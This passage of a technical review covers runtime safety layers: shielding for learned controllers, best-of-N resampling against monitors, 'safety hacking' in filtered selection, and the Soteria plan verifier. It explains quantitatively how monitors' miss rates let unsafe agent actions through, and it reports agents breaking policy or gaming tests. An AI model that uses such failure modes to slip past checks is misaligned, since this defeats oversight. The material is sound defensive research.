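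Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, applied the idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. At each step, the algorithm:

1. simulates the learned controller's next action;
2. simulates the backup controller from the resulting state for up to N steps;
3. carries out the learned action if the backup safely reaches a state that it can maintain indefinitely;
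4. carries out the backup's action otherwise.

A discrete shield must analyse every reachable state in advance, whereas this method tests only the next state, and the computation per step grows in proportion to N. For a walking robot, the backup might slow it to a standstill and then keep it upright. The robot doesn't have to stop completely each time, because the learned controller takes over again as soon as its next action passes the test.

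Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. Over runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned controller was already always safe, so the shield only reduced the distance covered. Over 1,000 steps, the learned controller was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded one always was. The formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because the verification used an approximation of the cart's equations of motion. Bastani also assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic and that the robot perceives obstacles accurately.

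### Planning the recovery for long-term reward

A backup controller that can only stop can prevent a robot from ever finishing its task. The learned controller heads for the goal, the shield stops the robot at an obstacle, and the same thing happens at the next attempt. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed response with a search for a recovery that also makes progress, such as steering around the obstacle.

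When the learned action fails the test, a planner looks for the sequence of n actions that maximizes

Σ γⁱ R(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

The sum runs over the steps of the plan. R is the reward for taking action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Q is a learned estimate of the reward that will follow the plan, so the planner can account for what happens beyond its horizon. The original backup must be able to recover from every state in the plan. If the planner finds no such plan, the original backup takes over, so the proof of safety still holds.

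Banerjee and colleagues also bound recovery regret, which they define as the expected reward lost by taking the recovery action instead of the best possible one. They prove that as the planner's search becomes exhaustive, this loss shrinks at least in proportion to γⁿ, so each extra step of planning reduces the bound by a constant factor.

They compared the two methods on eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles. The per-task results average about 21 interventions per episode for the dynamic version and 90 for the original, consistent with the paper's reported 76% reduction. (Its text gives the averages as 24.7 and 124.1, which don't match its table.) The benefit varied widely. On one task, interventions fell from 144 to 9 with one robot, but only from 145 to 105 with a robot that steers differently. On the hardest task, passing through two rotating walls, the average return rose from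 −0.9 to 13.0 for one type of robot and from 8.5 to 13.0 for the other. Three methods that discourage violations during training without blocking them had negative returns on all eight tasks, because their controllers learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles.

The search took 0.4 seconds per step whenever the shield intervened. In the braking example, the car would travel 8 metres during the search and would then be too close to stop in time, so it would have to start braking while the planner searched. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to help, since theirs was unoptimized Python on one processor core. Like the original method, theirs needs a perfect model of a deterministic world.

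Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, relax that requirement. Their system learns from experience how the robot moves and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It permits an action if the backup controller can recover with a probability of at least 1 − εₜ, where εₜ is the risk allowed at step t. The total risk over a run is at most the sum of the risks allowed at each step, so keeping that sum to 1% over 1,000 steps means allowing an average of 0.001% per step. The designer must still supply the backup controller and a set of states in which it is known to be safe.

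### When no valid trajectory arrives in time

A trajectory that passed every check can become dangerous as the surroundings change. If the planner takes half a second to produce the next one, a car at 20 m/s drives 10 metres on outdated information, and a pedestrian may step out in that time. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, note that most checks on driving software examine each trajectory but not the time between trajectories. They cite a benchmark response time of at most 100 milliseconds for self-driving vehicles, compared with 700 to 1,500 for people.

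Their time safeguard is part of a supervisor that runs on its own computer, separate from the planner. The supervisor records when the last valid trajectory arrived and, at each cycle, tests whether

t − t_received ≤ T_max

If the gap is too long, the supervisor reports a failure, just as it would for an unsafe trajectory. It doesn't need to determine whether the planner crashed, ran slowly or produced only invalid trajectories. Other components can then start a fallback.

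The supervisor took an average of 1.1 milliseconds to check a trajectory on an automotive processor, and never more than about 1.2 in the main comparison. A desktop computer was faster on average, at 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest check took 1.5. The slowest case matters more than the average for a safety deadline. These results show only that the check is fast enough. Moller and colleagues tested the prototype on recorded trajectories with artificial gaps. It detected and logged the gaps, but it had no fallback to trigger and didn't yet check for obstacles.

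*Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) suggests that a vehicle whose planner misses a deadline could use the latest safe trajectory from the unfinished calculation, continue along the rest of the previous trajectory, or follow a separately calculated one to a halt. Bastani treats a check that runs out of time as failed. This is safe because the backup is always ready. A system without one would have to choose between an unchecked action and no action.

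### Why software agents often have no brakes

Bastani observes that most robots have a state in which they can safely rest, such as hovering for a quadcopter. Stopping a vehicle has risks, though, and Autoware's planning validator checks for collisions with vehicles behind. For software agents, doing nothing is often unsafe. If an agent takes a shop's website offline to update its database and a monitor blocks a command halfway through, stopping there leaves the shop closed. Delay can do harm even when nothing is half finished. For example, an airline customer who asks to cancel just before the 24-hour limit can lose the right to do so while the agent waits for a review. Some shields make the agent wait while they calculate, and Könighofer and colleagues consider these suitable only where the wait does no harm.

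Some software has an equivalent of braking. A database can roll back an unfinished transaction, and Cordon can discard edits to its shadow copy. A developer could apply the fallback rule almost unchanged here, allowing a step only if the rollback would still work afterwards.

A car can follow the fallback rule and still reach its destination, because it can nearly always keep enough room to stop. But an email agent that had to keep every action reversible could never send anything. For irreversible actions, the check has to establish whether the action itself is right, because there is no fallback to limit the damage if it is wrong.

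## Sampling several candidates and discarding the unsafe ones

When a check blocks an agent's proposed action, the easiest response is often to sample another one from the model. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce an unsafe action on one try and a safe one on the next.

Resampling draws one candidate at a time and returns the first that passes the check. Filtered best-of-N draws N candidates, removes those that fail, and returns the remaining one that a selector scores highest. Best-of-N therefore depends on the selector as well as the check, and either can be wrong.

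Both procedures draw every candidate from the same prompt. When an agent instead revises its proposal after reading the monitor's reason for refusing, its later candidates depend on the earlier verdicts. If every candidate fails, the layer needs a fallback.

### What extra candidates gain

A driving model that has stopped at a stop sign can get stuck there. *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs the most likely next token. Drivers in the training data wait for different lengths of time before they set off, so at each moment waiting a little longer is more likely than starting, and a plan built from the most likely step every time never starts. Three driving models failed to start in 41% to 84% of the 82 test frames in which the car was stationary and human raters preferred a plan that set off.

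The remedy draws 16 random trajectories in addition to the greedy one. A small neural network scores all 17, using their speed, acceleration and heading, their agreement with one another, the probability that the driving model assigns to each, and the car's recent motion. The best-scoring trajectory replaces the greedy one only if its score is higher by a set margin. Over 1,916 other frames, the average distance between the planned positions and those the human driver actually took fell by about 15% for each model. For the smallest model, it fell from 2.06 to 1.74 metres. Picking the best of the 17 with hindsight would have reduced it to 0.90 metres, so the selection step missed most of the possible gain.

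| Driving model | Failed starts (82 frames) | False starts (22 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 84% → 17% | 5% → 32% |
| Qwen3-VL | 41% → 21% | 14% → 36% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 43% → 30% | 9% → 27% |

A false start means setting off when the raters preferred to stay put. There were only 22 such frames, so the increase is just four to six frames per model, but it appears in all three models, and a false start is the more dangerous mistake at a junction. The raters' scores barely changed on average. The scoring network receives nothing directly from the cameras, so it can't detect whether a pedestrian is in front of the car, and a collision check would have to come first.

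*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* reports that agents working in a terminal completed more tasks when several candidates were sampled per turn. On 89 tasks, the K2-Horizon model's success rate rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and to 76.7% with eight. The weaker Qwen3.6 rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four and to 55.2% with eight. Runs took 40% to 50% fewer turns but used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens. The models that selected among the candidates were stronger than the agents, so some of the gain may come from their better knowledge of the tasks.

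The selectors were told to pick the action most likely to make progress. They picked edits and tests more often than a random choice among the candidates would have, and read-only commands less often. This preference could lead the airline agent to cancel before checking whether a flight has been flown, because cancelling looks like progress and the check only reads a record. On 36 hard tasks, a language model judged that 3% of K2-Horizon's ordinary runs contained risky actions, compared with about 4% of its runs with sampling. For Qwen3.6, the share was 10% in ordinary runs and about 3% with sampling. Neither difference was statistically significant.

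### How often an accepted candidate is unsafe

Let p be the share of unsafe actions among the candidates for a step, m the check's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. Each draw has one of three outcomes:

- The candidate is unsafe and the check accepts it, with probability pm.
- The candidate is safe and the check accepts it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).
- The check blocks the candidate, and the layer draws again with the same probabilities.

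Blocks only postpone the result, so the share of accepted candidates that are unsafe is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula. More tries make the layer more likely to emit something, but they don't make its output any safer.

Suppose an agent has misunderstood its task and 90% of its candidates are unsafe. Suppose also that the check has the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode in March, so it misses 17% of unsafe actions (m = 0.17) and blocks 0.4% of safe ones (f = 0.004). A single draw then yields an accepted unsafe action with probability 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.153 and an accepted safe one with probability 0.1 × 0.996 = 0.0996. If the layer stops after one block, it emits an unsafe action 15% of the time. If it resamples until a candidate passes, that rises to 0.153 / (0.153 + 0.0996), or 61%.

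| Most draws allowed | Unsafe action emitted | Safe action emitted | Nothing emitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| 2 | 27% | 17% | 56% |
| 5 | 46% | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | 57% | 37% | 5% |
| No limit | 61% | 39% | 0% |

Safe completions rise too, so a developer who tracks only finished tasks would see an improvement. To reduce the figure for unlimited sampling to 5% with this agent, the check would need a miss rate below about 0.6%.

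Now suppose only 1% of the candidates are unsafe. One draw emits an unsafe action with probability 0.01 × 0.17 = 0.17%. Resampling until acceptance also gives 0.17%, because the check blocks only about one draw in 80 and a second draw is seldom needed. Resampling adds substantial risk only when the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions.

A layer isn't given the value of p, but its own blocks are evidence about it. Suppose p is 0.01 at 99 steps in 100 and 0.9 at the remaining one. After one block, the chance that p is 0.9 at the current step is about 38%. After two in a row, it is 97%. This is a good reason to set a low limit on tries.

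False alarms slow the agent down and also make an unsafe action more likely to get through, because each one discards a safe candidate and the next may be an unsafe one that the check misses. If a program can decide a rule exactly, the miss rate for that rule is zero, so the formula gives zero for any p below 1. The airline monitor, for example, would never let a premature cancellation through, however many it had to reject.

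These results assume that draws are independent, with the same p and error rates each time. In one extreme case where this fails, the check's misses depend only on the task, so it accepts every unsafe candidate in 17% of tasks and catches all of them in the rest. Resampling then emits an unsafe action in 15% of tasks, no more than a single draw would, and safe completions rise to 85%. In the other extreme case, the agent proposes only unsafe actions in 90% of tasks and only safe ones in the other 10%. If the check's errors are still independent from draw to draw, resampling until acceptance emits an unsafe action in 90% of tasks.

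Real agents probably fall between these two cases. A reviewer that misjudges the user's consent may well misjudge it the same way on every draw, as in the first case. If every plan an agent proposes would cancel a booking that is 26 hours old, then every plan breaks the policy, which resembles the second case.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined whether a weak model could match a strong one by rewriting its program until the program passed a set of tests. The study used short coding problems with few original tests, then ran the accepted programs on a much larger hidden set of tests. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

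Weaker models wrote more of these wrong programs that passed. For several of them, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of tries could have matched GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues also tested how a penalty for wrong programs changes the best number of tries. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted, even ignoring the cost of computing, and when the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all.

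Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of tries, which the formula doesn't predict for a single task. This happens because the model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving those where a wrong program is more likely to pass the check than a right one. The growth was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, a difference they couldn't explain. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are dated, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any check that sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

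In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how often the official verifiers of τ²-bench accept a solution that is almost right. These verifiers are programs that decide whether an agent has completed a customer-service task. For 146 airline and banking tasks, the researchers took the reference solution and either removed one step or changed one argument to a neighbouring value. In 89 tasks the verifier rejected every altered solution. In 33 it accepted at least one, and on those tasks it rejected 53% of them on average. The remaining 24 were airline tasks in which the right outcome was an unchanged database, and in 23 of these an agent that did nothing received full marks. The verifiers of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, are carefully written by hand, yet in 36 of 106 tasks they gave full marks to a reference solution with one piece missing.

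These verifiers judge finished work, so their miss rates don't carry over to monitors that judge proposed actions. The warning about testing still applies, because a developer who measures m on crude mistakes will underestimate it. Repeated draws from a competent agent will contain many mistakes that are almost right.

Zhang and colleagues mainly study verifiers that a language model writes for itself, which tend to err in the other direction, by rejecting correct solutions. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench, their system's verifiers rejected 89% of damaged solutions but accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions, with missing verdicts counted as errors. Using those rates in the formula with p = 0.9, 69% of accepted candidates are wrong. That is worse than the 61% for auto mode's rates, despite the lower miss rate (11% against 17%), because the verifiers reject more than half of the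 good candidates.

### Safety hacking

With best-of-N, the filter must classify many candidates correctly. If each candidate independently has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe but accepted, the chance of at least one such error among 100 candidates is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The selector determines how often the layer outputs an unsafe candidate that passed the filter. Suppose half of all candidates are safe and pass the filter. A random choice among the survivors would be unsafe about 1% of the time. A selector that always ranked an unsafe survivor first would choose one 39% of the time, and a selector that always ranked unsafe survivors last would almost never choose one.

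Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, call it safety hacking when the chosen candidate passes the learned filter but is in fact unsafe. Their main theorem bounds how often this happens. For any score t, let A(t) be the chance that a random candidate is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let B(t) be the same chance for an unsafe candidate. With N independent candidates, the probability of safety hacking is at least

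(1 − A(t))ᴺ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ᴺ

This is the probability that at least one unsafe survivor scores above t and no safe survivor does, in which case the selector must pick an unsafe one. A similar expression gives an upper bound.

Suppose t is the highest score that any safe candidate can get, so that A(t) = 0. If 1% of candidates are unsafe, are accepted and score above t, the bound is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. More generally, if accepted unsafe candidates are sufficiently overrepresented among the very highest scores, the probability approaches 1 as N grows.

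A very accurate filter doesn't prevent this. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which the filter accepts a share ε of candidates that are unsafe, the selector always prefers them, and the average errors of both the filter and the scores shrink towards zero along with ε. The probability of safety hacking with N candidates is still 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is 0.5%, it reaches 95% at about 600 candidates. A developer who knows only the filter's average accuracy therefore can't say how many candidates are safe to draw, because that also depends on the scores of the unsafe candidates it accepts.

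An agent's unsafe candidates may score well because skipping a required check is often the quickest way to finish, and a selector that rewards progress does not penalize it. Wachi and colleagues simulate a different mechanism. Unsafe candidates that pass the filter make up 1% of all draws and are worth a quarter as much as safe ones, but their scores are five times as noisy. The unsafe share of selections rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, because among thousands of draws the top score nearly always belonged to the noisy group. Choosing at random among the candidates that passed the filter kept the unsafe share near the original rate.

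The effect in real language models was much smaller. The researchers sampled 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with the safety model Llama Guard 3, and ranked those that passed with a reward model, which is trained to score the quality of responses. They used a separate classifier's labels as the ground truth for safety. The share of selected responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With 256 candidates, only unsafe responses passed the filter in 1.6% of cases, and in another 11.7% a safe response also passed but scored lower than the unsafe one selected.

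They then changed only the reward model. With the new one, unsafe selections fell from 9.1% to 6.8% as the number of candidates grew. So safety hacking isn't inevitable at these sample sizes, and the choice of reward model can reverse the trend. Some of the 9.1% may just be disagreement between two imperfect classifiers.

The theorem covers candidates that a system draws independently, filters once and ranks once. This describes a single turn of an agent with a fixed history, but not a whole run, because each choice changes what the agent proposes next. The paper leaves open whether that makes the problem worse.

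### Robot arms with a faulty simulator

In robot control, the same simulator can both check candidates for safety and score them. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 75 short action sequences at each decision and simulated every one. Half of a candidate's score was for avoiding violations, such as touching a simulated human hand, and half was for progress on the task. The researchers then introduced known errors into the simulator, either by adding noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects or by making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

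The results below cover 60 task cases with ten repetitions each, and the faulty row averages the three kinds of error.

| Simulator used for selection | Safe completion, 1 → 75 candidates | Runs with a violation, 1 → 75 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| Faulty | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |

On average, sampling more candidates didn't reduce safety even with a faulty simulator, but most of the safety benefit disappeared. In some groups of tasks, it made safety worse. In the hardest human-safety tasks, with the arm simulated as too responsive, going from 30 to 75 candidates lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. When the robot had to place a banana, with the arm simulated as too weak, going from 5 to 50 candidates raised violations from 40% to 80%. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples because they show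 the effect strongly, and the banana figures come from only ten runs per setting.

Putting safety first didn't solve the problem. In a separate analysis, the researchers kept only the candidates that the noisy simulator predicted to be safe, then chose the one with the most progress. At the same saved decisions, the number of unsafe selections rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The filter couldn't correct the simulator's errors because it relied on the same simulator to judge safety. Part of the increase may come from decisions where none of 5 candidates looked safe but one of 75 did, since the count excludes decisions where no candidate passed the filter. Those are still real failures, because the larger sample led to an unsafe action where the agent would otherwise have refused to act.

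### Softer selection

Part of the trouble is that the top score is the most likely to be an overestimate, just as the highest bidder in an auction has often overvalued the item. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses a hedge called soft best-of-N, which picks candidates at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). With a large λ, the top-scoring candidate is almost always picked, and with a λ of zero, every candidate is equally likely. Suppose one unsafe candidate survives the filter with a score of 0.9, alongside two safe ones with 0.8. Ordinary best-of-N always picks the unsafe one, while soft best-of-N with λ = 10 picks it 58% of the time.

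Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-N and some related methods, true quality either moves steadily in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best N, and their algorithm HedgeTune finds it. But HedgeTune needs examples with both the selector's score and the true quality, so a safety layer would need labelled examples of the mistakes its filter lets through.

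Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection with 75 candidates. At the better settings, safe completion rose by about four percentage points for both kinds of arm error, and violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2% for one and from 9.5% to 7.2% for the other. Soft selection helped less when positions were noisy, and no single setting was best in every case. They also adjusted the weights of safety and progress, which reversed the decline in the human-safety tasks but, across a wider set of cases, made outcomes worse when the arm was simulated as too weak.

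The softest possible selection is a random choice among the survivors, and its risk is the same fraction as for resampling until acceptance, pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)). Wachi and colleagues call this share κ and prove that a selection rule can depart from it by at most

√((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

Here C measures how strongly the rule concentrates on particular survivors, and it equals 1 for a random choice. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the risk can't exceed about 11%, however many candidates the layer draws. The paper's soft method keeps C bounded, which limits both the damage from a bad selector and the benefit from a good one. With the second reward model, it selected unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. If κ is already 61%, as it was for the misguided agent, softening the selection won't make the layer safe.

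### Pessimistic scores

Softening treats every high score with the same suspicion. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of unusual candidates, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on the kinds of text it rarely met in training. They train a small network on typical responses to reproduce the reward model's internal features. On an unfamiliar response the network's prediction is poor, and the size of its error, α, becomes a penalty:

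pessimistic score = score − λα

On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.1%. On a harder and more varied set of reasoning problems, which the network had not been trained on, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 candidates from 1.7% to 11.0%, still below ordinary best-of-N's peak of 17.3%. Ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most typical response gave 22.1%, so using the score lowered accuracy on that set.

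These tests measured correct answers, not safety, and a typical candidate isn't necessarily safe. If an airline agent habitually cancels without checking, the premature cancellation is its most typical candidate and receives almost no penalty, while the careful sequence would look unusual. Pessimism should help most when unsafe candidates are rare and the selector scores them too highly.

### Hard checks before learned scores

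In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) rely on checks that a tool can carry out, such as running a program or testing whether a robot arm can reach a point. The system discards any candidate that fails any of three such checks, regardless of its other merits. It then ranks the rest by a weighted score, or abstains if none remain.

On 25 programming tasks that required code to be both correct and secure, choosing among eight candidates per task raised the average security score for all four models. The score rose from 0.66 to 0.94 for Qwen3-Coder but only from 0.80 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder, whose first attempts were already good. The hard checks tested only whether a program could be parsed, imported and run on one example. The candidates that passed were then ranked using test results and code analysis, and this ranking also beat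 choosing among them at random, so the hard checks don't account for all of the improvement.

Having a language model set the ranking weights for each task worked no better than using equal weights, because the remaining candidates' scores were too close together for the weights to change which one ranked first. On 150 competitive programming problems, choosing the program that passed the most available tests worked better than using the full weighted score. With Qwen2.5-Coder, programs chosen this way passed 67.6% of the hidden tests, compared with 65.6% for the weighted score and 48.1% for the first sample. A developer with limited time would probably gain more from adding another reliable test than from adjusting the weights.

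Selection can't produce a safe plan if the model proposes only unsafe ones. In two of 15 robot planning scenes, some of which had fragile objects near the robot's path, all twelve candidates from the main model were unsafe. Ramesh and Huang's system lowered a plan's score for poor clearance from fragile objects but didn't disqualify the plan, so it chose an unsafe one in both scenes. If clearance had been a hard check, the system would have abstained.

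## Verifying the whole plan before the first action

A selector that chooses among sampled plans can only abstain when all of them are unsafe. A plan verifier can also report which rule a plan would break, so the agent can repair the plan before it calls any tool.

Soteria, built by He and colleagues, verifies a tool-calling agent's whole plan before the agent takes its first action. It needs a plan with explicit branches, a contract for each tool, and a specification of the policy.

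### Plans, contracts and rules

A tool contract consists of a precondition, which states what must be true of the inputs, and a postcondition, which states what the tool guarantees about its output. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. A contract covers a single call, while policy rules such as the flown-status rule relate calls to one another.

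In Soteria, a language model drafts the contracts and rules from the policy document and the tool descriptions. The researchers went through the policy clause by clause to correct the drafts and add what was missing, which took a few hours for each benchmark.

The plan is a guarded transition system, a graph of states joined by transitions. Each state is a stage of the procedure, and each transition makes at most one tool call. A guard, which is a true-or-false condition on the data collected so far, determines whether a transition may be taken. Here is the faulty airline plan in simplified notation:

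```
LOOKUP:       resv = retrieve(RES123)     -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = booking_age(resv)     -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                   -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel(RES123)              -> DONE
```

`DONE` and `NOT_PERMITTED` are final states. The plan never checks whether the customer has flown.

### Three checks on every path

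The verifier can't run the tools, so it reasons from what the contracts and guards guarantee. Let Σ(s) stand for the facts that hold whenever the plan reaches state s. Suppose a transition out of s has guard g and calls a tool with postcondition Q. The facts at the next state are then

Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Q

If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier combines their facts with "or". In the airline plan, the facts build up like this:

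| State | Facts on arrival |
|---|---|
| LOOKUP | There is a reservation ID |
| CHECK_AGE | `resv` is what the lookup tool guarantees for that ID |
| CHECK_RULES | Also, `hrs` is the age of the booking |
| DO_CANCEL | Also, `hrs` is at most 24 |
| NOT_PERMITTED | Also, `hrs` is more than 24 |

With these facts, Soteria makes three checks:

1. **Tool preconditions.** For every call, Σ(s) and the guard together must imply the tool's precondition. If they don't, the plan might call the tool with invalid arguments.
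2. **Progress.** Every state must be reachable, and every state that isn't final must have at least one open transition whatever the data turn out to be. The guards at `CHECK_RULES` cover all cases. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have left the plan with nowhere to go.
3. **Policy.** Every path to a final state must obey every rule.

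The third check needs a history, although nothing has happened yet. The verifier therefore keeps an imaginary log for each path, with the position, arguments and result of every relevant call. It also tracks which tools' outputs each variable came from, so a rule can require that a refund amount come from a reservation lookup and not from the model's imagination. The flown-status rule then says that for every cancellation i in the log there is a flown-status check j with

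step(j) < step(i), reservation(j) = reservation(i), result(j) = true

where "true" means that no flight has been flown. Soteria passes these conditions to Dafny, a program that tries to prove statements about all possible runs of a piece of code.

### Finding and repairing the missing check

On the path through `DO_CANCEL`, the imaginary log contains one cancellation and no flown-status checks. No entry can serve as j, so the proof fails and Soteria rejects the plan. It then reports the failed rule to the planner and requests a new version. In the main tests, the planner could retry up to eight times.

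The planner has to add both a flown-status call after the lookup and a guard that sends the plan to `NOT_PERMITTED` if the flight has flown. The verifier has to allow for either result of the call, so without the guard, one path would still cancel a flight after the call showed it had flown.

Language models have difficulty writing such plans correctly in one piece, so Soteria has a library of separately verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. The main plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier relies on the sub-plan's contract instead of checking its steps again. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 when the planner had to write out every step. About half passed on the first attempt with the library, compared with a quarter without it.

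### Later steps and dead ends

A plan verifier can enforce some rules that a blocking monitor can't. For example, one rule for Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computing tasks, requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. If the agent forgets, there is no tool call for a monitor to block, but a verifier can reject any plan with a path that writes a file and finishes without reading it back.

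It also rejects a plan that lacks the flown-status check, and does so before the agent books anything, so a late block doesn't leave the customer who was switching flights with two bookings.

The progress check shows only that the plan always has a next step. A plan can pass this check even if it books the replacement, finds that the customer has already flown, and halts, leaving the customer with two bookings. To prevent this, someone would have to write a rule that the agent must confirm eligibility before it books.

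### Why Soteria still needs a monitor

Verification can fail for every version of a plan, because the planner runs out of retries or Dafny runs out of time. Soteria then proceeds with the version that passed the most checks and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't verify.

By default, Soteria doesn't restrict the agent to the plan, even when the plan is fully verified. It gives the agent the plan as a worklist, which shrinks as results arrive, and lets the agent choose which tools to call. This is useful when a customer asks to cancel RES123 and also to look up RES456, because the agent can do the harmless lookup even though it isn't in the plan. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan, so it would block that lookup. It accepts only fully verified plans and runs without a monitor.

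In worklist mode, the monitor checks each call's precondition, adds the call to the real history, and tests the rules against the updated history. It is fast because it compares concrete values without proving anything. After the tool runs, the monitor also tests the postcondition. If the postcondition fails, Soteria aborts the task, because the verifier relied on a contract that turned out to be false. If a rule requires a later step, the monitor can only report at the end that the step is missing.

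There is another reason to keep checking a robot's actions after verifying its plan. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that a valid plan can still lead to unsafe proposals for individual movements, or to contact errors from which the robot can't recover. For example, a plan to put a cup on a shelf doesn't specify how hard the gripper will squeeze.

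### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon. They compared it with an agent that had no guardrail, a language model that judged each action, AgentSpec, and another rule-based monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts. All of them used the same models and policy documents.

No Soteria run broke a rule, while the baselines avoided violations in at most 93% of tasks. For each model, the table lists the best baseline's safe success rate, followed by Soteria's.

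| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The smallest is two extra tasks out of 43.

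The largest gain was for Opus on retail, and blocking explains little of it. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 53.5% of the retail tasks and broke a rule in only 7% of all retail tasks. It mostly failed because it gathered the right information and then didn't act. In one task, it made 11 lookups for an exchange and then handed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, but always made it when it had a plan that named the change and its arguments. I think this is evidence for planning more than for verification.

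On Toolathlon, agents completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it if violations are ignored. Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks unguarded and 8 with Soteria, and Haiku completed 7 unguarded and 4 with Soteria. Soteria still did better on safe success because most of the unguarded completions broke a rule.

The airline figures need a different caution because Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of the 50 tasks. Such an agent also breaks none of Soteria's rules, so its safe success rate would be about 46%. That is higher than the best baseline for both Gemini and Haiku. Soteria reaches 88% with Opus, but its 60% with GPT-5.4-mini is only about 14 points above the rate for doing nothing.

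The main results also come from a single run per task. In a separate test, He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, limiting planning retries to three to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

### How much verification contributes

An ablation, in which the researchers added the components one at a time, shows what each contributed on the airline tasks.

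| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans too | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the monitor too | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

With verification alone, each model committed three fewer violations, and GPT-5.4-mini completed one more task while Gemini completed no more. The monitor removed all the remaining violations, and GPT-5.4-mini completed five more tasks and Gemini 12 more. Agents apparently strayed from verified plans quite often.

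So the perfect conformance comes from the monitor. The ablation doesn't show how much verification adds once a monitor is in place, because no configuration combines a monitor with an unverified plan. Even an unverified plan may well help the agent recover from a block. A developer would most want results for that missing configuration before adopting a verifier.

### What it costs

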